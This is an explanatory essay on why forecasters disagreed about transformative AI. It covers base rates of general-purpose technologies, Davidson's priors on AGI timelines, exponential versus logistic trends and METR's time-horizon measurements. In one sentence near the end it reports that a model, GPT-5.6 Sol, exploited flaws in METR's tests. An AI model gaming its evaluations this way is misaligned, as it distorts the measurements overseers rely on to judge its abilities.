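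It is also much easier for a technology to join the list than to transform society. Lasers pass all six tests, according to Bekar and colleagues, but they fitted so easily into the existing economy that they caused no great upheaval. Mokyr reports that, in the book's account, steam was the only general-purpose technology from 1760 to 1830 and played a fairly small part in the industrial revolution. Transformative AI means AI with effects as large as that revolution's, so there may be only two close precedents, the industrial revolution itself and the beginning of farming.

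### The growth record

Economic growth offers another way to measure how rarely technologies transform society. In mid-2023 the journalist Arjun Ramani and the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang published the best-known version of the argument from growth, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, in The Gradient. They point out that in the world's most advanced economy, the trend growth of income per person has never exceeded 3 per cent a year. Electricity, modern medicine, computers and the internet did not push growth past that rate, so Ramani and Wang want strong evidence before expecting AI to do so.

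They explain the limit with the economist William Baumol's idea that the parts of an economy that are hardest to improve hold back the rest. Their example is an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size. Suppose people spend 50 hours writing and 50 hours building, and always want articles and buildings in the same proportion. Faster writing cuts the time needed for the same output from 100 hours to 50.5, so in 100 hours they can produce just under twice as much.

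The same logic applies to research. If an experiment requires someone to read the literature and then move fluids between test tubes, automating the reading still leaves scientists waiting for the lab work. Ramani and Wang conclude that AI would have to transform every essential sector and every step of invention to break the historical pattern.

Arguments of this kind can produce very low probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, broke the event into necessary steps and multiplied their probabilities. Such a product shrinks quickly, and modest changes in the inputs change it a lot. If ten steps each have a 60 per cent chance, the product is 0.6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 11 per cent, almost twenty times as high. The steps may also be linked, since a breakthrough that makes one easier may make others easier too. Each probability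 should then be the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, which people find hard to judge.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars that industry insiders had made since 1960. The predicted dates for 27 of them had passed by the time they wrote, and all 27 were wrong. This is good evidence that people close to a technology expect it too early, but weaker evidence that the technology will never come, because a forecast with the wrong date counts as wrong even if the cars arrive later.

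Investors seem to have shared the doubts. Ramani and Wang cite work by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish on long-term interest rates. If people expected AI to make them enormously richer soon, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and inflation-adjusted rates would rise. In 2023 those rates were low over 10, 30 and 50 years.

The growth argument's weak point is its short record. Growth was close to zero for most of history, as Ramani and Wang acknowledge, and then it accelerated. A careful observer in 1700 who used the same method would have ruled out the growth of the next three centuries. The 3 per cent limit comes from the period since the last such change, and that period provides little evidence about how often these changes happen.

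### How the same evidence leaves people apart

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why starting points matter so much. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

Suppose a result such as GPT-3 is ten times likelier if the scaling hypothesis is true than if it is false. A doubter who starts at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99. The result turns these into 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. A proponent who starts at 20 per cent has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71 per cent. Further results of the same strength would have these effects:

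| Results seen | Doubter | Proponent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| One | 9% | 71% | 62 |
| Two | 50% | 96% | 46 |
| Three | 91% | 99.6% | 9 |

The two people agree about every piece of evidence and neither makes a mistake, yet the first result more than triples the gap between them. An onlooker in 2020 would have thought that the proponent was carried away and the doubter was ignoring the obvious. The gap closes only as more results come in, and more slowly if those results are not independent. Successive GPT models were not fully independent tests, because the same laboratory built them in the same way. Different starting points may also help explain why forecasters and AI experts who later argued the matter at length barely changed one another's minds.

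Rarity explains the disagreement only if the doubters started with low estimates because they thought transformative technologies were rare. The evidence for that is mixed. Most of the language researchers whom Michael and colleagues surveyed in 2022 accepted that AI could plausibly transform society this century, though few thought scaling would be enough. Someone could call transformation plausible while giving it a 5 per cent chance, but most of these researchers did not seem to regard the idea as outlandish. They doubted scaling, and the rarity of transformative technologies has little bearing on that doubt. The record of earlier AI methods would have been a more relevant base rate for them, since none of the methods that enthusiasts had expected to lead to general intelligence had done so.

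Low starting odds do not explain the incumbents' behaviour very well either. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) puts the computing cost of GPT-3's training run at about $4.6 million. A company that gave the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance would have broken even on average if success were worth $460 million, a small sum to Google or Microsoft. Staff and failed experiments made the full cost higher, and a company can't take every bet with a 1 per cent chance of paying off. But Google or Microsoft could have afforded even ten times the cost, so low odds were a poor reason not to try the idea at all, even if they were a good reason not to stake the company on it.

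### Estimating arrival from failure alone

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what probability a person should assign to AGI before looking at any details of AI research. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who learns each year how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), Epoch AI's plain guide to Davidson's report, describes the model as a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail.

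The simplest version uses a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n straight failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. By 2020, researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 was about 20 per cent. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

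Davidson therefore let the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/N, then in his preferred version the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). The chance of at least one success in the next k years works out as

k / (N + n + k − 1)

His central choice for N was 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. By 2026 there had been 70 failures, so the formula gives 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent, for the following ten years.

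The number fell almost entirely because six of the sixteen years had passed. Those years of failure made the isolated person only slightly more pessimistic, lowering the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. ChatGPT came out in those six years, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because the isolated person hears only that AGI has not arrived. Davidson lists it as a weakness of his approach that it leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. He points out that this omission can also make the model too optimistic about the near future, because the best systems in 2021 were visibly far from AGI.

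He concludes that decades of failure, a common reason for doubt, are not strong evidence that AGI is far away. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent must have thought from the start that building it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The answer also changes with what counts as a trial. If progress comes from researchers, it makes more sense to count each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work that people have put into AI. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, while the American research workforce as a whole had grown by 4.3 per cent, so AI was getting through its trials unusually fast. If progress comes from computing power, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rise accordingly:

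| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low, central and high columns use first-year chances of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100. The final column starts counting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Davidson combined the approaches, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

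The compute row comes close to begging the question. Davidson acknowledges that it adopts the hypothesis that bigger training runs drive progress, which proponents and doubters disagreed about. Someone who accepts that hypothesis gets 15 per cent, while someone who counts years gets 4 per cent from the same history. Even then, the figure depends on how much companies will spend. With the central first-year chance and one set of assumptions about the value of research, Davidson gets 7 per cent if the largest run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13 per cent if it costs $100 billion.

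Some readers rejected the method entirely. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objects that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability that could govern all later trials. Davidson defends the trials as only a device for spreading probability over time. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and the two models' results agreed to within a factor of two after a few simulated decades. He had tested only a few such models and didn't think this settled the matter.

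### Which past cases to count

Davidson had no direct way to measure the first-year chance, so he drew it from four reference classes. He thought all four arguments fairly weak and warned against taking the exact numbers seriously. The last column shows what each would mean in the calendar-year model:

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50, cautiously 1/300 | 0.5% to 12%, cautiously 4% |
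| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

He gave most weight to the ambitious technologies. He listed 11 successes of scientific fields, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for people remembering successes better than failures. The conjectures had the best data but were the least relevant to AGI. He assumed only two precedents for the transformative developments, and thought there might be none.

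A more sceptical forecaster could base the estimate on all invention. People have tried to save themselves work for as long as there have been societies, so the search for AGI arguably began around 5000 BC. Davidson's model then gives about a 0.2 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, whatever chance the user assigns to the first year. Using such a broad class avoids selecting only favourable cases, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance rose to between 1 and 7 per cent. The bunching in the list of general-purpose technologies supports this weighting.

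The case for comparing language models to general-purpose technologies is that they too started out crude and have uses in many kinds of work. Someone who made this comparison in 2020 could have thought it fairly likely that language models would matter a great deal. The comparison would have given them much less reason to expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, since most general-purpose technologies never caused one.

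Doubters can also compare the scaling hypothesis with earlier forecasts that extended a trend in computing or technology. Those forecasts share the form of its argument, and a method that has failed before may fail again. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes several of them. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that runaway technological change was inevitable, partly because of trends in computer hardware. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made a similar argument and put the turning point in the mid-2040s.

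Adams was wrong, but he had no theory of machine intelligence, and his curve measured coal. The date Kurzweil predicted has not yet arrived. Very few forecasts therefore both resemble the scaling hypothesis and have come due, which is reason for caution but not enough to estimate a number. The proponents' curves also differed from these forecasts because Kaplan and colleagues had measured the quantity they were predicting, a language model's loss, while Adams and Kurzweil drew conclusions about civilisation from one trend. The comparison fits claims about transforming society better than claims about the next model's loss.

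### Facts or views of history

Reference classes give such different answers that the disagreement may not really have been about language models. Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue something close to this. They divide the debate into transformationalists, who expect AGI to remake society, and sceptics, who don't. They think the two groups disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period people can sensibly make predictions, and whether technology will keep accelerating, advance steadily or stagnate. They say the answers are "not liable to scientific proof" and rest on beliefs about history.

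The two sides did not divide clearly over whether intelligence requires biology. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be intelligent, but most of the language researchers who rejected the strong claim about scaling cannot have thought so, since so many of them also accepted that AI could plausibly transform society.

Differences in time span fit the disagreement better, though mainly among people arguing about society. Fisher and Severini contrast Kurzweil, who traces his trend back to the Big Bang, with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his analysis of AI's economic effects to ten years because he distrusted longer forecasts. Sam Altman, who wrote of "Moore's Law for everything", belongs with Kurzweil. Kaplan and colleagues do not, because they made no claim about the course of history and estimated where their own trend would break down.

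Whether technology will keep accelerating is partly an empirical question, because a view of history can produce a forecast that events contradict. Fisher and Severini give an example. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who prefers curves that level off, fitted one to internet use in 2005 and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the share in the United States was about 92 per cent and rising. Modis had described his figure as notional, so this was not a severe test.

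Their best evidence that such views matter is how differently people read the same data. They cite a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and see it as a warning that innovation may slow. Davidson used Bloom's data to note that the number of researchers had grown exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Both readings are consistent with the data, since each researcher achieves less but there are many more of them. Whether progress slows depends on whether research effort can keep growing. AI systems that did research would add to that effort, so anyone who expects such systems will find Bloom's result much less discouraging.

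So Fisher and Severini are largely right about the claim they set out to study, that AI will transform society. They are less right about the dispute over scaling between 2017 and 2022. Researchers could test the technical questions in that dispute by training larger models to see whether loss would keep falling and whether abilities would appear at a size anyone could afford.

### How fast a society takes up an invention

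People still disagreed about AI's effect on society after language models had become capable, and much of the disagreement was now about the speed of adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption would be slow. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet. The two distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the largest effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve, because the last step is the slowest, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

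The history of electricity supports them. As Bekar and colleagues describe, a steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central shaft, and the machines that needed the most power had to stand nearest to it. Electric motors gave each machine its own power, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. That helped make the assembly line possible, but the new methods took decades to spread. Ramani and Wang add cases in which people don't fully use technology that already exists. London, for example, has employed drivers on its underground trains long after it became possible to automate at least part of their work.

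The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast AI progress, published a reply in 2025 called *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that people have adopted AI much faster than the electricity comparison implies, including doctors and lawyers, whose professions Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to be cautious. It also argues that the most important early user may be the AI company itself, which can use its models to speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to reorganise.

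Individuals' quick uptake of AI is evidence against the strongest form of the slow-adoption view, but a technology can spread quickly without transforming society. Lasers did so because they fitted the existing economy, and for the same reason they changed its structure very little. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is fitting AI into existing work in roughly the same way. Electricity had its greatest effects only after owners rebuilt their factories around it, and nobody has shown that firms can make such changes much faster now.

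The argument about AI companies is harder to answer from history, because an electric motor could not help design a better motor. Ramani and Wang had already considered this argument and called it "a narrow path". They thought that many of the hurdles they described would also slow the automation of AI research, and that even very intelligent machines would not be enough to automate all research and development.

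## The dispute over whether exponential trends last

People who accepted the measured curves and thought a transformative technology was possible in principle could still disagree about whether the curves would continue. Proponents of scaling expected them to continue long enough to matter, while many doubters expected them to level off before then.

The argument for trusting a long trend is that nobody can list the inventions and obstacles of the next ten years, but the trend reflects many past ones, so its rate is a reasonable guess at the combined effect of those to come. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown needs a reason to think the coming years will be worse than the past ones. "It can't go on forever" is a poor reason, because it was equally true in every year the trend continued. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, held for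 more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and a sceptic could have raised the same objection in any of them.

Kaplan and colleagues' loss curve had held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Laplace's rule, the starting point for Davidson's model of when AGI will arrive, gives a rough probability that the curve will continue. If each order of magnitude counts as a trial, eight successes and no failures give a 9 in 10 chance that the curve holds for one more, and a 9 in 13 chance, about 69 per cent, that it holds for four more. The choice of trial is arbitrary, but with any similar choice the curve is more likely than not to continue in the near term.

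Skeptics argue that exponential growth always ends because it depends on finite resources. A model trained with ten times the compute needs more chips, electricity and money, and usually more text. Growth usually ends without much warning, because a shortage has little effect until it is close. Skeptics don't have to know which resource will run out first to make this argument. Smooth growth so far doesn't show that the trend will continue, because a curve also looks smooth when it is about to bend.

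Both arguments are sound and compatible. The trend will probably continue next year, but it will certainly stop one day. The two sides disagreed about whether it would lead to transformative AI before it stopped.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

The simplest model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the moment when y reaches half of K. Long before t₀, the formula gives almost the same values as ordinary exponential growth:

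y(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t₀))

The exponential divided by the logistic is 1 / (1 − y/K), so the gap between the two depends only on y/K, the fraction of the ceiling already reached. The logistic curve's growth rate also falls, from r at the start to r × (1 − y/K).

| Share of the ceiling reached | The exponential overstates the curve by | Growth rate left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% of the early rate |
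| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 50% | a factor of 2 | 50% |
| 90% | a factor of 10 | 10% |

When a quantity following a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, an exponential fitted to the early data is only 11 per cent too high. Estimates of what AI models can do are often uncertain by a factor of two or more, so nobody could detect that gap in them. Yet the quantity will reach half its ceiling after about 3.2 more of its early doubling times, which is less than two years if it had been doubling every seven months.

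For the same reason, forecasters can learn almost nothing from early data about how high the ceiling is. Growth towards a ceiling a hundred times above today's level would so far differ by about 1 per cent from growth towards one ten thousand times above it. This is as much a problem for doubters as for proponents, because a doubter who fits a logistic curve has to assume a ceiling. Theodore Modis's forecast of internet use shows how wrong that assumption can be.

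Some flattening also comes from how progress is measured. Test scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so as models keep improving, their scores will trace an S-shaped curve even if their underlying ability isn't levelling off.

### One curve after another

Proponents answer the logistic argument by saying that a single method may level off, but people then switch to another, and several overlapping S-curves can add up to something close to one long exponential. On this view, a doubter can be right about the limits of today's method and still know little about the field as a whole.

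Successive technologies can sustain a trend, but such sequences also end. Passenger travel became faster with the railway, the car and the jet, then stopped getting faster because too few passengers found any successor to the jet airliner worth the cost. Anyone who extrapolated from past speeds in 1960 would have been badly wrong, and nothing in those speeds would have indicated that the trend was about to end.

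The reply that a new method will revive the trend after each slowdown can't be disproved unless its supporters set a deadline. Without one, they can count any slowdown as a pause. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify the quantity, the expected rate and the delay that would count as failure. For example, someone might predict that the length of task AI can handle will double every seven months, and agree to give up the claim if it hasn't doubled in two years. The reply is also much stronger when the next method already works on a small scale than when people only hope that somebody will invent one.

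### How trend forecasts have performed

The best general evidence comes from technologies outside AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer, polystyrene and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each possible past date, they forecast costs in the following years using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

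Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock. This differs in an important way from drawing a straight line through the data. Under a straight-line model, a surprisingly good year is a temporary departure and costs return to the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the trend carries on from the new position.

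To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond averaged the most recent m yearly changes and extended that average τ years ahead. They measured the error in units of the technology's own yearly volatility, and derived its expected square:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it is the larger source of error once the forecast reaches further ahead than the m years of data behind it. With m = 5, the value they mostly used, the typical error on a logarithmic scale is five times as large for a forecast ten years ahead as for one a year ahead, and about nine times as large at twenty years.

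A forecaster can be almost certain that the cost of transistors will fall a lot over ten years and still have only a vague idea of how far. The cost fell by an average of 39 per cent a year, or 0.50 in logarithmic terms, with a volatility of 0.24. The forecast for ten years is a 150-fold fall. If we take that volatility as known, the typical error is a factor of 3.7 in either direction, so the outcome would usually lie between a 40-fold and a 550-fold fall.

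Using five years of history, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They report that the formula described the forecast errors well once they allowed for good and bad years tending to cluster. They found several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Expert opinion was not obviously better, since for several decades experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by roughly a factor of three.

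These results favour the proponents' general attitude to trends, with important reservations. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that had improved, which left out cases like nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. In a technology's early years, a forecaster doesn't know which group it will end up in. Their data also measure cost, and a cheaper transistor still does the same job, whereas proponents of scaling predicted that models would do new jobs. Finally, the technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic. Volatility rose by about 0.76 for each additional 1.0 in the yearly rate of improvement, so a forecaster should allow wider margins for AI than for almost anything in the sample.

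### Intuition and fast growth

Psychologists have found that most people greatly underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the early values of a series that multiplied by about 2.7 every year and asked them to predict the tenth. The correct answer was about 22,000, and 90 per cent of participants gave less than half that.

According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people giving these answers behave as if growth were steady but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. They would treat a quantity that doubles at every step as if it grew by 15 per cent or less. As the title indicates, showing people more of the series didn't help. According to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people did better with falling series, and about a quarter of them answered those correctly.

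The tendency to underestimate exponential growth probably explains only the doubts of casual observers. The experiments tested unaided intuition, whereas researchers plot exponential trends on logarithmic axes, where they become straight lines that are easy to extend. The experiments also define the right answer as continued exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most or all of the real processes behind such problems have a limited carrying capacity, so a logistic model may suit the long run better. A participant who reasonably expected growth to slow down would therefore have scored badly.

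### The compute trend that slowed

Proponents' first public argument from an exponential trend in AI itself was about compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 11-fold each year. It had grown 300,000-fold in total, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced sevenfold growth. OpenAI concluded that, as long as the trend continued, people should prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities".

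The growth trend OpenAI had measured in the largest training runs did not continue. By early 2021, as far as outsiders could tell, the largest run had less than doubled in size, while the trend implied more than ten doublings. Growth then resumed, and Epoch AI later estimated it at about five times a year, which is still extremely fast but less than half the rate OpenAI had measured.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned within two months of OpenAI's post that experiments growing at the rate it reported would soon become unaffordable. The arithmetic supports him. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020. If the largest run had grown at OpenAI's rate from there, one run in 2025 would have cost about $900 billion at 2020 computing prices, or about $160 billion if those prices had halved every two years. With the same fall in prices but growth of five times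 a year, the run would have cost about $2.5 billion, which a large company can pay.

So the doubters were right about this trend, and for the reason they gave, but their forecast about compute was a poor guide to what language models would be able to do. The slowdown did not hurt those models much. The largest training run in OpenAI's data was for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-2 had used only a small fraction of that compute. Language models could therefore grow more than a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 while the largest training runs overall barely grew.

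Others doubted that the trend was good news even while it lasted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used it to argue that AGI might be near. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel replied that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If the progress of those years had required 300,000 times as much computing, it had been very expensive and might not continue once the spending boom ended.

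### The time horizons that steepened

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known trend in AI ability. It collects software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then has a model attempt the same tasks repeatedly and fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-4's was about four minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a skilled person that long, regardless of how long GPT-4 itself took.

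METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 3.4 hours by early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, but METR measured about 12 hours for that model. The update also found faster doubling in more recent data, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

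Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, but even the bottom of the interval is well above 3.4 hours. In March 2026 METR also changed how it fitted its curves, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. At the recent pace, horizons grow enough to offset that cut in about a month, so the correction hardly affects the comparison.

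Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that the forecast's error, a factor of 3.5, was larger than usual but not extraordinary. A doubling every 196 days is faster than any improvement in their data, but if their link between speed and volatility extends that far, a forecast one year ahead should typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The error could also have been in the opposite direction.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, describes her own underestimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real. By early March she considered that much too conservative. She had calculated the exponential correctly, so exponential-growth bias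 can't explain her error. She had relied mostly on the slower long-run growth rate, and Opus 4.6 then raised the starting point to 12 hours in February. Even at the slower rate, growth from there reaches about 38 hours by the end of December.

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite could not measure much beyond this. METR called results above 16 hours unreliable, and in May it estimated only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least that long. METR (2026) had a different problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had examined with the same setup. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more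 than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

### The "wall" of late 2024

The clearest test of the doubters' position came in November 2024, before most of these measurements. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Commentators said that scaling had hit a wall, and Sam Altman replied on social media that there was no wall.

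OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and described it as its largest yet. Users often praised its conversation and general knowledge, but smaller models OpenAI had already released were better at mathematics and programming. It was also very expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers within months.

Visible gains from pretraining had slowed, but that doesn't mean the scaling law had failed. Kaplan and colleagues' formula had always implied small reductions in loss for large increases in compute, and OpenAI has not published the figures outsiders would need to check whether GPT-4.5 fell short of its scaling curve. A model could have matched the curve exactly and still disappointed its users. The blogger nost had warned of something close to this in 2021.

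Doubters who expected AI's abilities to stall as a result were wrong, because by then developers had a second way to improve their models. In September 2024 OpenAI had shown an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make such models by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. The model attempts many mathematics or programming problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that led to correct ones. The model therefore learns from its own successful attempts as well as from human-written text.

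The horizons in Lee's article show what followed. The doubling times come from these rounded figures and the models' release dates:

| Model | Released | Horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | under 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 3 months |

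Measured AI ability began improving faster just after reports that scaling had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Proponents of lasting exponential trends could fairly claim that a new curve was taking over from an old one. Reasoning models already had a name and early results before the reports appeared, so this claim could be tested, and it held up.

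It is less clear whether this was a success for the scaling hypothesis. The result fits Amodei's version, since his memo had listed reinforcement learning among the objectives worth scaling. But people who had expected larger pretrained models to be enough turned out to be wrong.

Doubters can describe the same events as two logistic curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that the abilities of base models, which have only had pretraining, grew exponentially at first and then reached a plateau, while rapid improvement in reasoning kept the total rising for a time. It fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons. This account is plausible, but the curve can't show that gains from reasoning are running out because, as with any such fit, the ceiling lies beyond the data.

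A better reason to expect the recent pace to ease is that companies can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. It began as a small part of the training budget, so they could multiply it many times over in a short period without spending much more in total. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Progress would then lose its extra speed, though the longer trend might continue.

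### What the tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers, because it measures success on a particular kind of task. He cites limitations that METR itself had listed: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less.

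*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) adds a statistical criticism. It reanalyses METR's public data and treats a model's success rate at every task length as a more complete summary than its 50 per cent horizon. Two models with the same horizon can differ greatly in how reliably they handle short tasks, and reliability often determines whether people can use a model unsupervised.

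Companies have begun to publish figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

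Ramez Naam makes the doubters' case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates the length of research task that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The METR trend, extended using a broader index of test scores, implies tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than that trend predicts.

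The difference in growth rate matters more than the difference in level. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at a doubling every four months, real work would be some 20 months behind the benchmark. But if the difference in growth rate lasts, real work will fall further behind every year. OpenAI's figures on this are mixed. By October its agents succeeded on four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than they had in March on tasks half as long. At those success rates, which were below 80 per cent, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, but at 80 per cent it had grown slowly. A few months of data from one company, about tasks its own staff chose to hand over, can't establish a long-run growth rate at either level of success.

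METR has tried to measure some of what its chart left out. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The tests included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR staff asked the models to design new evaluations and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

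The recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where the result may not be clear for years. Performance on checkable tasks can therefore grow exponentially while judgement improves much more slowly. The horizon record is good evidence of that exponential growth, but weak evidence about how fast judgement is improving.

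### What steady gains cost

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised a more general doubt in his 2025 essay "The Scaling Paradox". He argued that the smooth curves AI companies present as good news also show how inefficient scaling is, because steady improvement has required exponentially growing resources. On this view, progress looked impressive because companies were willing to keep multiplying their spending.

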